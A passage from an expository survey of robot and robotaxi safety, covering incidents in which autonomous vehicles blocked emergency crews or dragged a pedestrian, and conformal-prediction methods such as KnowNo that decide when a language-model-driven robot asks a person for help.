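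According to TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, the news site TechCrunch counted at least six emergencies up to March 2026 in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo. In June, an officer moved one that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building. Small robots can get in the way too. Tandon and colleagues list a food delivery robot that hesitated while crossing a road in 2025 and held up a fire truck.

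### Freezing and the opposite fault

These reports cover both cars that stop in front of an ambulance and cars that drive past flares into an emergency scene. More caution would help with the second fault but could make the first worse.

Several of the most serious regulatory actions concern cars that kept driving, not cars that were too cautious. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because they could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after repeated incidents of this kind (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

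Robots can also stop for reasons other than doubt about a hazard. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reported. Police suspected a system failure. Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries. The incident shows the harm stopping can do, but not how often a pessimistic safety checker causes a stop.

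The blocked ambulances are harder to classify. A car may stand still because it judges every movement unsafe or because it never recognised the ambulance. Totals such as Austin's 230 don't show which happened, and they also include other faults.

### Needless braking

Braking for a hazard that isn't there can cause a crash before the vehicle has stopped. In August 2024, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software of 1,194 vehicles (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2024). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* attributes the recall to unexpected braking, which could increase the risk that a vehicle following closely would hit the robotaxi from behind. Sometimes the software reacted wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. In other cases, the sensors became less precise because the following vehicle was so close.

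Cars with human drivers can have the same problem. Justia's recall listing *FORD ESCAPE 2023* describes a misaligned radar that could mistake an overhead object for one in the car's path, making the car slow down or stop.

The danger is that the driver behind needs time to react. At 50 km/h, a driver one second behind has a gap of 14 m but travels 21 m in the 1.5 seconds before braking. If both cars brake equally hard, the car behind hits the one in front. The recalls show that needless braking is a hazard, but not how often it happens.

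### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Koopman reconstructed what followed from two investigation reports. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over out of traffic.

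The software had classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect the woman under the car. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), until it detected that its wheels were slipping and slowed to a stop. If it hadn't detected the slipping, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise recalled the software because it could try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary", in the company's words as quoted by NHTSA. It estimated that without an update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023).

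Tandon and colleagues present this crash as a case in which a sudden stop caused more harm, but in Koopman's timeline the dragging began when the car left its first stop. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that the car could have avoided the dragging entirely by waiting for their confirmation.

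The car had also braked too late. It could have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. So the case is an argument against a fixed routine that treats the side of the road as safer than the middle whatever has just happened, rather than against caution.

### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's main reply to its critics is that its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. According to SFist, the company also told CNN that the reported incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and that it has more than halved the emergency calls its staff make about passengers. Waymo says that during major emergencies in Austin, it now keeps its cars out of a surrounding area at least as large as the city requested.

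Waymo's safety claim and the cities' complaints can both be true. A crash rate measures collisions per mile, so a delayed ambulance or a stranded bus does not affect it. If two drivers collide while swerving around a stationary robotaxi, the crash may not appear in the robotaxi's record. If a robotaxi brakes needlessly and is hit from behind, a comparison based on fault may count the crash against the other driver.

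Crash statistics can capture some of the harm from stopping. One cyclist has sued over brain and spinal injuries she says she suffered in a collision with Waymos blocking a bike lane. Developers need a separate measure for harm that doesn't show up in crash statistics. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* proposes 12 criteria for deciding whether a driverless system is ready for release, and lists "impeded progress" separately from predicted collision risk.

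The share of rides with an incident is a poor measure of harm, because one stop outside a fire station may do more harm than thousands of stops on quiet streets. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need the rate at which they block emergency vehicles. Neither the regulator's letter nor the cities' totals include that rate, so it is unclear how much worse robotaxis are.

### Including the cost of stopping in the decision

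Under the rule given earlier, a robot should stop only if *pM*, the expected harm of proceeding, is greater than *S*, the harm of stopping. *S* may be small and nearly constant in a kitchen, but on a road it depends on where the car stops and how long it stays.

Suppose a car stopped in a fast lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit each minute, and that the crash would be as bad as hitting the hazard it stopped for. The car should then stop only if *p* exceeds its chance of being hit while it waits. In the earlier example with rare hazards, *p* was about 2% after an alarm.

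| Time until the car can leave | Chance of being hit | Less harmful choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 0.5% | Stop |
| 20 minutes | 2.0% | About equal |
| 60 minutes | 5.8% | Proceed |

The risk per minute is invented, but the example shows that the same alarm can justify opposite decisions, depending on how soon help arrives.

A car can usually slow down or pull over as well as stop or keep going, and it should choose the option with the lowest expected harm. After the Cruise crash, the car could either stay stopped in a city lane or pull over. If dragging a trapped person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking that lane for a few minutes, the car should pull over only if the probability that someone is trapped is below 0.1%. The probability was far higher, because the car had just hit something in its lane after losing track of a pedestrian there.

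Estimating *S* is difficult. The car has to watch the traffic behind it and recognise an approaching ambulance. *S* also depends on what other cars in the fleet are doing. One stopped robotaxi may leave room to pass, but about ten that stalled together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 blocked narrow streets. The company that chooses the value of *S* doesn't deal with all the consequences, since police officers and firefighters spend time moving its cars.

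A higher *S* also leads to more misses. Cars that already enter closed construction zones would do so more often if their developer raised *S* without making them better at detecting those zones.

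## How does a robot decide when to ask a person?

A robot that is unsure whether to go ahead can ask a person instead of stopping. If it asks whenever its model's confidence falls below a fixed cut-off, nobody knows how many mistakes the rule lets through, because confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called KnowNo. An engineer chooses a target error rate ε, and KnowNo uses conformal prediction on a set of examples to calculate the cut-off that meets it. Several later methods for robots controlled by language models build on KnowNo.

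Ren and colleagues designed it for ambiguous instructions, which can also be dangerous. If someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, choosing the metal one could start a fire.

### Planning as a multiple-choice question

KnowNo gives a language model a written description of the scene and the instruction. The model generates four different next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It shuffles the options, labels them A to E and prompts the model for the letter of the correct one. The model computes a probability for each letter before it outputs one, and KnowNo uses these five probabilities as confidence scores.

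The letters avoid a problem with whole sentences, which tend to be less probable the longer they are. When Ren and colleagues scored full sentences instead, the robot asked for help more often in all three groups of simulated tasks, with the rate rising from 18% to 32% in one group, from 69% to 82% in another, and from 79% to 100% in the last.

Conformal prediction then discards the options with low probabilities, and the rest form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks a person, who picks the right option or halts the robot if the right option isn't in the set. If the right choice is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the action.

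### How conformal prediction sets the cut-off

The engineer first collects *N* calibration cases, which are example situations with a known right answer. The score of case *i* is

*s*ᵢ = 1 − (the model's probability for the right answer)

A high score means that the model gave the right answer little probability. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank

*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

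as the threshold *q*. The brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, the prediction set contains every option whose probability is at least 1 − *q*. The coverage guarantee is then

P(the right answer is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the *N* calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places in the combined ranking. With 19 calibration cases and the 18th smallest score as the threshold, the new score has at least an 18 in 20 chance, or 90%, of falling at or below it.

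As with the discs around pedestrians, the guarantee holds even when the model is poor, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more questions.

### An example with 19 cases

Suppose an engineer has 19 calibration cases. The 18th smallest score is 0.80 and the largest is 0.93. The robot now hears "put the bowl in the microwave", and the model gives these probabilities:

- plastic bowl in the microwave: 0.71
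- metal bowl in the microwave: 0.15
- an option not listed here: 0.06
- both bowls in the microwave: 0.05
- plastic bowl next to the microwave: 0.03

What the robot does depends on the target error rate.

| ε | Required rank | Lowest probability kept | Options left | Robot's reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.20 | Plastic bowl in the microwave | Acts |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.07 | Plastic or metal bowl in the microwave | Asks |
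| 0.01 | 20 | 0 | All five | Asks |

At ε = 0.01, the formula gives ⌈19.8⌉ = 20, but there are only 19 scores. The only safe threshold is one that no score can exceed, so every option stays in the set and the robot always asks, even when the answer is obvious.

To avoid this, the required rank must not exceed *N*, which means *N* must be at least 1/ε − 1. For ε = 0.01, the condition is 0.99(*N* + 1) ≤ *N*, so the engineer needs at least 99 cases. With exactly 99, the threshold is the largest score, so a single mislabelled example could make the robot ask almost every time.

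A small calibration set can also produce a bad threshold by chance, because the guarantee averages over all the sets the engineer might have collected. With 19 cases and ε = 0.10, about one calibration set in 12 produces a threshold with a true error rate above 20%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, so that 99% of calibration sets would meet the target. To keep errors below 15% this way, an engineer has to calibrate for about 11%. Labelling 400 cases took about 1.5 hours for tasks with a single decision and 4 hours for longer ones.

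### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee again depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. A threshold calibrated in an office kitchen is therefore not guaranteed to work in a workshop, or even in the same kitchen once people start phrasing their requests differently.

The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate across cases, so a robot can meet it and still get many unusual tasks wrong. Suppose 90% of a robot's tasks are routine and 10% are unusual. If the robot gets 5% of the routine tasks and 55% of the unusual ones wrong, its overall error rate is 10%, which meets a 10% target.

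This is a serious limitation for a safety checker because hazards are rare. If 1 scene in 1,000 contains a hazard, a checker could miss every hazard and still meet a target error rate of 1%. To limit misses, an engineer has to calibrate on hazardous scenes separately, and a 1% limit requires at least 99 of them.

Ren and colleagues report a case in which a robot should have asked for help, though no harm came of it. Someone told it to put the soda in the drawer without saying which of two drawers they meant. The model favoured the top drawer so strongly that no other option stayed in the set, so the robot didn't ask. The person did mean the top drawer, and the test counted the case as a success. If they had meant the other drawer, the robot would have put the soda in the wrong one without asking.

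When the prediction set contains the right action, the robot finishes the task only if it can carry out that action and, when it asks, the person chooses correctly. Ren and colleagues assume both, although people make mistakes.

### Tasks with several steps

In a longer task, each action the robot takes changes the situation it faces next. The steps are therefore not independent, so the ranking argument doesn't apply to each one separately.

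KnowNo treats each task as a single case. It scores each calibration task by the step at which the model gave the right action the lowest probability, then applies the resulting threshold at every step of a new task. If the right action clears the threshold at the step where its probability is lowest, it clears it at all the others too, so at least 1 − ε of tasks have the right action in the set throughout. A crowd planner can similarly calibrate one radius from the largest error in each scene.

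An engineer could instead divide ε evenly among the steps, as a crowd planner can divide it among its discs. If ε is 10% and the task has ten steps, each step is allowed a 1% error rate, so its threshold must cover 99% of calibration cases instead of 90%. More options then stay in the sets, so the robot asks more often. The engineer also needs at least 99 calibration tasks, compared with 9 for the whole-task method.

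Much of this caution may be unnecessary. If the same 1% of tasks confuse the model at every step, the true error rate for whole tasks is 1%, far below the target of 10%. Ren and colleagues criticise earlier planning methods as too conservative because they add up errors in this way. Their own method helps most when errors cluster in the same tasks. If errors at different steps are independent, ten steps at 1% each give a total of 9.6%, close to the target, so a long task needs a strict threshold with either method.

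### How often KnowNo asked for help

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm that moved blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about the object ("the receptacle"), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the bowl"). They ran 200 trials for each type of vagueness with a target success rate of 85%, and KnowNo came closer to the target overall than the other methods. The robot asked for help in 18% of trials when the instruction was vague about the object, 79% when it was vague about the number and 69% when it was vague about the position.

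The main baseline, Simple Set, treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches the desired success rate. At some success levels, KnowNo's help rate was 24 percentage points lower than Simple Set's. Another baseline, in which the model listed the plausible options itself, completed only 35% of the tasks with vague positions.

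Three tests used real robots. In one, a two-armed robot received only ambiguous instructions. It asked for help in nine of ten trials and succeeded in nine. The other two tests compared KnowNo with Simple Set. In these, an arm sorted three toy foods by a person's tastes, only some of which were given to the model, and a mobile robot fetched or put away items in an office kitchen. The target success rates were 75% for sorting and 85% for the kitchen. For a fair comparison, Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set until it chose the right plan as often as KnowNo.

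| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Help rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reduced the help rate by 14 percentage points in both comparisons, but the robots still asked for help often. The sorting figures count single steps; over whole tasks, the arm needed help at least once in 92% of trials with KnowNo and in every trial with Simple Set. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because only about 86% of its actions succeeded, and the guarantee doesn't cover failed actions.

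Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen tasks, without the robot, on GPT-3.5, a weaker model that was biased towards the letters D and E whatever the options were. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. A better score should therefore let the robot ask less often with the same guarantee, and most of KnowNo's successors try to improve the score.

### Reasoning before answering

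*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) has a language model reason about a task before it rates the options. The researchers first gave the model 400 tasks with their correct answers and had it write down why those answers were right. For a new task, the robot's software adds the three most similar examples to the prompt. The model then explains which options are safe and fit the request, and conformal prediction uses the probabilities it gives afterwards.

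Liang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 written kitchen tasks, some with hazards. They also measured needless questions, because a low help rate is not a virtue when an instruction is truly ambiguous. At a target of 85%, the results were:

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective planning with conformal prediction | Introspective planning alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
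| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Clear tasks with a needless question | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Wrong answers when the robot was certain | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

The percentages imply that 78 of the tasks were clear and that needless questions fell from 40 to 5. The robot also asked about slightly more of the ambiguous tasks than before, so its help rate fell only because it asked fewer needless questions.

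The robot was certain more often, which largely offset the improvement in wrong answers. If it acted alone whenever it didn't ask, it was confidently wrong in about 8% of all tasks with either conformal method. Unsafe actions were rare, at 1.0% with KnowNo and 1.5% with introspective planning.

The last column shows the model's own choice of plausible options, without conformal prediction. It did better on every measure except the help rate, but it has no guarantee and no setting for the error rate. An engineer who trusts it is assuming that future tasks will go as well as the test did. Liang and colleagues describe the gap as an open problem.

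### Can the robot do this here?

A language model may also assign probability to impossible actions. If someone asks for their coffee mug, it might propose picking up a mug when there isn't one on the counter. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) multiplies each option's probability by a feasibility score before comparing it with the threshold.

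They tried several feasibility scores. The simplest is 1 if every object in the proposed action appears on the list of detected objects, and 0 otherwise. Another is the probability the language model gives to "True" when asked whether the action is possible and safe. Unlike the object check, this method lowers the score for putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

In kitchen tasks with a real wheeled robot, using the product of these two scores reduced the help rate from 63% with KnowNo to 42% at the same success rate of 70%. People did the lifting because the robot had no arm. In simulated block tasks, using the object list alone reduced the help rate from 30% to 9% at a success rate of 60%. Mullen and Manocha compared the methods across many thresholds instead of calibrating for one target, so they showed that the scores were better but didn't test a guarantee. Conformal prediction can use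 the improved scores too.

### Asking only when the answer matters

A robot has no reason to ask a person about uncertainty that doesn't affect what it should do, such as whether the person is sorting "vegetables" or "produce" when both go in the same bin. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to people's intentions. The robot picks out the intentions that seem likely enough, works out the best action for each, and asks only if those actions differ.

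The method also adjusts the model's "temperature", a setting that makes its probabilities more even or more extreme. It tests many combinations of temperature and threshold on 400 calibration cases and accepts only those that pass a statistical test. An engineer can set a limit on the help rate as well as on errors. If no combination passes, the method cannot certify both limits with that model and those calibration cases.

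In one simulation, a robot vehicle and a simulated human driver had to pass through five narrow hallways without meeting in the same one. The robot could ask which hallway the driver had chosen. Its help rate fell from 58% with KnowNo to 27%, while its success rate barely changed, from 87% to 86%. The help rate fell less on real robot arms, from 98% to 87% when one arm sorted household objects and from 93% to 85% in a sorting task with two arms, with success rates of about 75%.

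Lidard and colleagues also tried better predictors in the hallway. As the success rate without help rose from 59% to 68% and then to 100%, the help rate fell from 27% to 4% and then to zero. Robots with newer models should likewise ask for help less often than those with the older models used in most of these experiments, but only where the uncertainty comes from the model and not from an ambiguous request, such as one that could refer to either of two drawers.

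### Training a model to ask less

KnowNo and the methods above leave the language model unchanged. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, train the model with the prediction set in mind. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right action. Their method adds a penalty when the right action is in the set but a wrong one is too:

penalty = max(0, *p* − (1 − *q*))

*p* is the probability of the most likely wrong action, and 1 − *q* is the cut-off, the minimum probability an action needs to enter the set. Training therefore pushes the probabilities of wrong actions below the cut-off. Because the model changes during training, the software recalculates the cut-off at regular intervals. The penalty fades out when the right action is missing from the set, so that the model learns to include the right action before it learns to exclude wrong ones.

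Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma3-1B, to control an agent that moves objects around a grid. Before training, the model needed help at every step.

| Target success rate | Help rate, ordinary training | Help rate, CoFineLLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

The benefit shrinks as the target gets stricter. Even a low rate of help requests per step also adds up over a task. At the 95% target, the agent asked for help at fewer than one step in ten but still needed a person in half of its missions.

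Wang and colleagues then changed the layout and the objects without recalibrating. CoFineLLM's help rate was 6.0%, compared with 11.7% for ordinary training, and both models still met the 95% target in 80 new missions. However, the guarantee doesn't cover such changes, and the kinds of task stayed the same. Mullen and Manocha had less success fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on their block tasks. Its help rate rose by 14% on average, mainly because it did badly on kinds of ambiguity missing from its training data.

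### Questions and corrections

A person's answer is of little use if the robot cannot do what the person wants. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) covers this case for robot arms. A control model generates ten movements, a second model predicts what the cameras would see after each one, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. These descriptions, such as "the robot inserts the block into the right hole", are the options in the multiple-choice question, along with "none of the above".

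If the prediction set contains a single movement, the robot makes it. If it contains several, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" is left, a person takes over the controls and corrects the movement, and the robot later learns from the correction.

To get better probabilities, the vision-language model lists what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning is, then rates the outcomes for each meaning. If someone asks for the block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", the list has to include the possibility that they may be left-handed, even if all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. When the model was only told to reason step by step, it treated almost every request as ambiguous, and the robot asked for help nearly every time. Reasoning did help in Liang and colleagues' tests, where the model was given examples based on correct answers.

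Yuan and colleagues measured the share of time steps at which a person intervened. In one baseline, a person watching the robot decided when to step in, and in the other, the robot called for help when several copies of its control model gave conflicting outputs.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues' method | Person decides | Copies disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putting a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
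| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut and peg | 6% | 20% | 27% |

These figures make the new method look somewhat better than it is, because they count a spoken question as one time step however long the person takes to answer. Neither baseline uses conformal prediction, so the comparison can't show whether the method improves on KnowNo. The tests were also small, with 80 calibration cases and 40 test cases at a target of 85%.

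### Where perception confidence gets lost

KnowNo's prompt presents the detected objects as facts: "On the counter, there is a Coke, a bottled unsweetened tea, and a Pepsi." The language model doesn't receive the detector's confidence scores, so it can plan with high confidence even when those scores are low. In the plant example, the detector gives the half-hidden power strip a confidence of 0.40. If the software lists only objects above 0.50, the description omits the strip, and the model may rate pouring as almost certainly fine. If the cut-off is 0.30, the description includes the strip as though it were certainly there.

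Ren and colleagues name detector errors as a main limitation. Their detector often confused dark toy foods such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so they kept these out of the same scene. In principle, calibration can account for such errors if the engineer runs the real detector on the calibration cases and labels the right action from the actual scene. But the robot would then ask more often in all scenes, because the planner would still have no information about which ones were hard for the detector.

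Later methods deal with only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues' simulator supplies an exact description of the scene, so their main results don't depend on perception. In their household sorting test, Lidard and colleagues gave camera images directly to a vision-language model, so an unclear view can affect its scores. Yuan and colleagues also start from images, but their guarantee assumes that the written descriptions of the predicted outcomes are faithful. If a description leaves out a spill, the set of options may look safe.

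One of Mullen and Manocha's feasibility scores averages the detector's probabilities for the objects in a proposed action. In simulation, where the object list was perfect, this worked less well than checking whether the objects were on the list. In 20 real scenes, a vision-language model wrote the list. It listed objects that weren't there in four of the scenes, and the detector's scores were very useful for filtering these out. In the other scenes, checking the list still worked better.

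Another approach is to calibrate the detector. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) applies conformal prediction to both object detection and path planning, on a small computer carried by the robot. For the object under the plant, a calibrated detector could give the planner the set "power strip or shadow" instead of a single label. The planner could then check whether pouring is safe in both cases, and the robot would need to ask only if it isn't. If the detector's sets leave out the true object in at most 5% of scenes, and the planner makes a mistake in at most 10% of scenes when the true object is included, the combined system fails in at most 15%. A stricter overall target requires larger sets from the detector, the planner or both, so the robot asks more questions.

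## How should the error rate be set when human help is limited?

A robot makes fewer mistakes if it asks more questions, but someone has to answer them. With a fixed model and a single threshold on its uncertainty, a designer can choose the error rate or the help rate, but not both.

Suppose a household robot makes ten decisions in a morning, and its estimates of how likely it is to be wrong are calibrated. The table ranks the decisions by uncertainty. The last two columns give the overall rates if the robot asks about that decision and all those listed before it, and every answer it receives is correct.

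| Request | Chance the robot is wrong | Help rate | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (No questions) | | 0% | 10% |
| Heat the bowl (there are two) | 40% | 10% | 6% |
| Put the soda in the drawer (there are two) | 25% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Water the plant (half-hidden object below) | 15% | 30% | 2% |
| Wipe up the spill | 8% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Bring my mug | 5% | 50% | 0.7% |
| Throw out the leftovers | 3% | 60% | 0.4% |
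| Put away the knives | 2% | 70% | 0.2% |
| Fill the kettle | 1% | 80% | 0.1% |
| Close the fridge | 0.5% | 90% | 0.05% |
| Turn off the light | 0.5% | 100% | 0% |

An error rate of 2% requires a help rate of 30%. If the household will help only 10% of the time, the error rate rises to 6%, and the designer needs a better model to reach 2% without more help.

Each further question also lowers the error rate by less. The first lowers it by 4 percentage points, the fourth by 0.8 and the last by 0.05. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes that, in general, the returns diminish in this way as the desired error rate falls. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the classic work on systems that may decline to decide, showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone. If a robot's probabilities are calibrated, an engineer can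 therefore estimate its error rate from how often it would ask at each threshold, without checking which actions were wrong.

### When a question is worth its cost

Chow also derived the best threshold, which has the same form as the earlier rule for stopping. If *p* is the probability that the robot's choice is wrong, *E* the cost of an error and *A* the cost of asking a person who answers correctly, the robot should ask when

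*p* > *A* / *E*

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a system that chooses between two labels, where the penalty for declining to choose is 0.2 times the penalty for an error. The system should choose a label only if that label's probability is above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the estimates need to be accurate only near the threshold.

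Suppose a question takes half a minute of someone's time. If the robot puts a mug in the wrong cupboard, the owner loses 2 minutes, so the robot should ask only if it is more than 25% likely to be wrong. If it heats a metal bowl in the microwave, the damage and the risk of fire might be as bad as losing 500 minutes, so it should ask if it is more than 0.1% likely to be wrong. A robot with a 5% chance of being wrong should therefore put the mug away without asking, but ask about the bowl.

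Using a single threshold for both cupboard and microwave decisions wastes questions. Suppose the robot makes 90 decisions about cupboards and 10 about the microwave. In each group, a fifth of the decisions each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the rest each have a 1% chance.

| When the robot asks | Questions | Expected cupboard errors | Expected microwave errors | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
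| Above 5%, for both actions | 20 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 51 minutes |
| Always | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 minutes |
| Above 25% for cupboards, 0.1% for the microwave | 10 | 2.52 | 0 | 10 minutes |

With separate thresholds, the robot asks the fewest questions and has the lowest total cost, although it makes the most errors. With a single threshold, nearly all of the robot's questions are about mugs. KnowNo has the same weakness when an engineer calibrates it to one ε for every action.

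The burden of asking can vary too, since a question at three in the morning is more disruptive than one at breakfast. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's framework in which the penalty for declining to predict varies by case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

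An engineer could calibrate KnowNo separately for each type of action, but there may be too few examples of rare and dangerous actions to calibrate for a strict error-rate target. It is simpler to have the robot always ask for help with them.

### Spending a fixed budget

Sometimes the number of questions is fixed in advance. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the total cost of errors while keeping the share of declined cases below a limit.

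If the robot in the cupboard example may ask only five questions, it should rank its decisions by *pE*, the expected loss from a mistake, rather than by *p*. It would then ask about the two uncertain microwave decisions and three of the other eight. If it ranked by uncertainty alone, it would ask mostly about mugs, because 18 of the 20 most uncertain decisions are about cupboards.

The ranking also shows whether the budget is too small. A sixth question would prevent an expected loss of 5 minutes and take half a minute to answer, so the household should allow it. An eleventh would save only 0.2 minutes, which is less than the time needed to answer it.

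Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, built a help budget into a robot that learns by imitating a person, who can take over the controls. The supervisor chooses the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help, such as 1%. The software then scores each situation in two ways:

- Novelty is the amount of disagreement among several copies of the control model, each trained on a different sample of demonstrations.
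- Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish the task.

The software sets a threshold for each of two scores, novelty and risk, at the value that only 1% of past situations exceeded. The robot calls for help when either score exceeds its threshold. In a simulated task, novelty triggered a call at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The total was almost twice the intended 1% because each threshold allowed 1% on its own.

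With ThriftyDAgger, a robot that could call a person for help picked up a ring and threaded it over a peg in all 20 trials. Two earlier methods in which the robot also decides when to call succeeded in 17 and 11 trials. In a second experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, they received 7.9 calls on average, the robots completed 9.2 tasks, and the players found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the better of the earlier methods, they received 10.0 calls, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, and the players found 21 pairs.

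The budget limits the number of calls but not their length. During training, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 calls and 44 human actions per successful run, while LazyDAgger needed 1.46 calls and 13 actions. ThriftyDAgger saved the supervisor effort only if each interruption took at least as much effort as about 52 actions. ThriftyDAgger also fixes the help rate but does not set the error rate, because the robot asks for help in the worst 1% of situations, whether they are dangerous or merely unusual.

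### Sharing supervisors across a fleet

When several robots share a few supervisors, helping one robot means making another wait. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (*Fleet-DAgger*, 2022) give each robot a priority score and send the next free supervisor to the robot with the highest score. Their preferred version gives top priority to robots that can no longer continue, then to those that are most uncertain, then to those most likely to get stuck. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free.

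One study measured a fleet's completed tasks per unit of human time, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, its method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. But the simulated supervisors were trained algorithms that could switch between robots instantly. With four real robot arms and two people, the method did only slightly better than the alternatives.

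The experiments also showed that answering the most obvious call for help isn't always the best use of a supervisor. In a difficult task with a robotic hand, resetting robots that had dropped an object mostly didn't help, because they were likely to drop it again. In the test with real arms, the robot was sometimes uncertain only because several pushes would have worked equally well, so ranking robots by uncertainty can mean sending a supervisor to one that doesn't need help.

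### Will the person help?

Asking for help works only if someone is willing to respond. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MICoBot, a system that divides household tasks between a robot and a person through conversation. It estimates how long each would take to do a step, including the time the robot would lose to failed attempts. It then multiplies the person's time by a factor that reflects the greater value of human effort, and divides the result by the chance that the person will agree to help, which a language model estimates from the conversation so far.

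Suppose the factor is 3 and the person has a 50% chance of agreeing. A job that takes the person 10 seconds then counts as 60 seconds, and the robot should ask only if doing the job itself would take longer than that. If the chance of agreeing falls to 25%, the same job counts as 120 seconds.

In trials with 18 people, MICoBot completed 78% of tasks, compared with 28% for a language model that assigned the steps without these estimates. People also did more of the steps with MICoBot, 40% instead of 18%. Their extra effort doesn't fully explain the result, because MICoBot also did better than a calculated baseline that randomly gave people the same share of the steps and assumed that neither side ever failed at a step it could do. Negotiation also helped, and acceptance of the robot's requests rose from 55% to 86% during the conversations.

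MICoBot counts a failed step as lost time, which is reasonable for packing a gift box. For a dangerous step, it would also have to count the harm from failure. Otherwise, the robot might attempt the step itself just because the person seemed reluctant to help.

People may be willing to help a robot but unable to. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave people in an online game the same written requests, such as to connect two robot parts. People who could see the relevant labels or instructions succeeded in 76% of trials, and those who could not succeeded in 48%. If help fixes a mistake with probability *g* and otherwise changes nothing, the robot should ask when *p* is greater than *A*/(*gE*). With these success rates, the threshold would be about 1.6 times as high for an uninformed helper as for an informed one.

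### Learning when help is useful

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to estimate from experience whether help would make a difference. The robot explores tunnels and similar places, where it can get stuck or keep searching the same area. A remote operator can help by placing a waypoint on the map for it to drive to.

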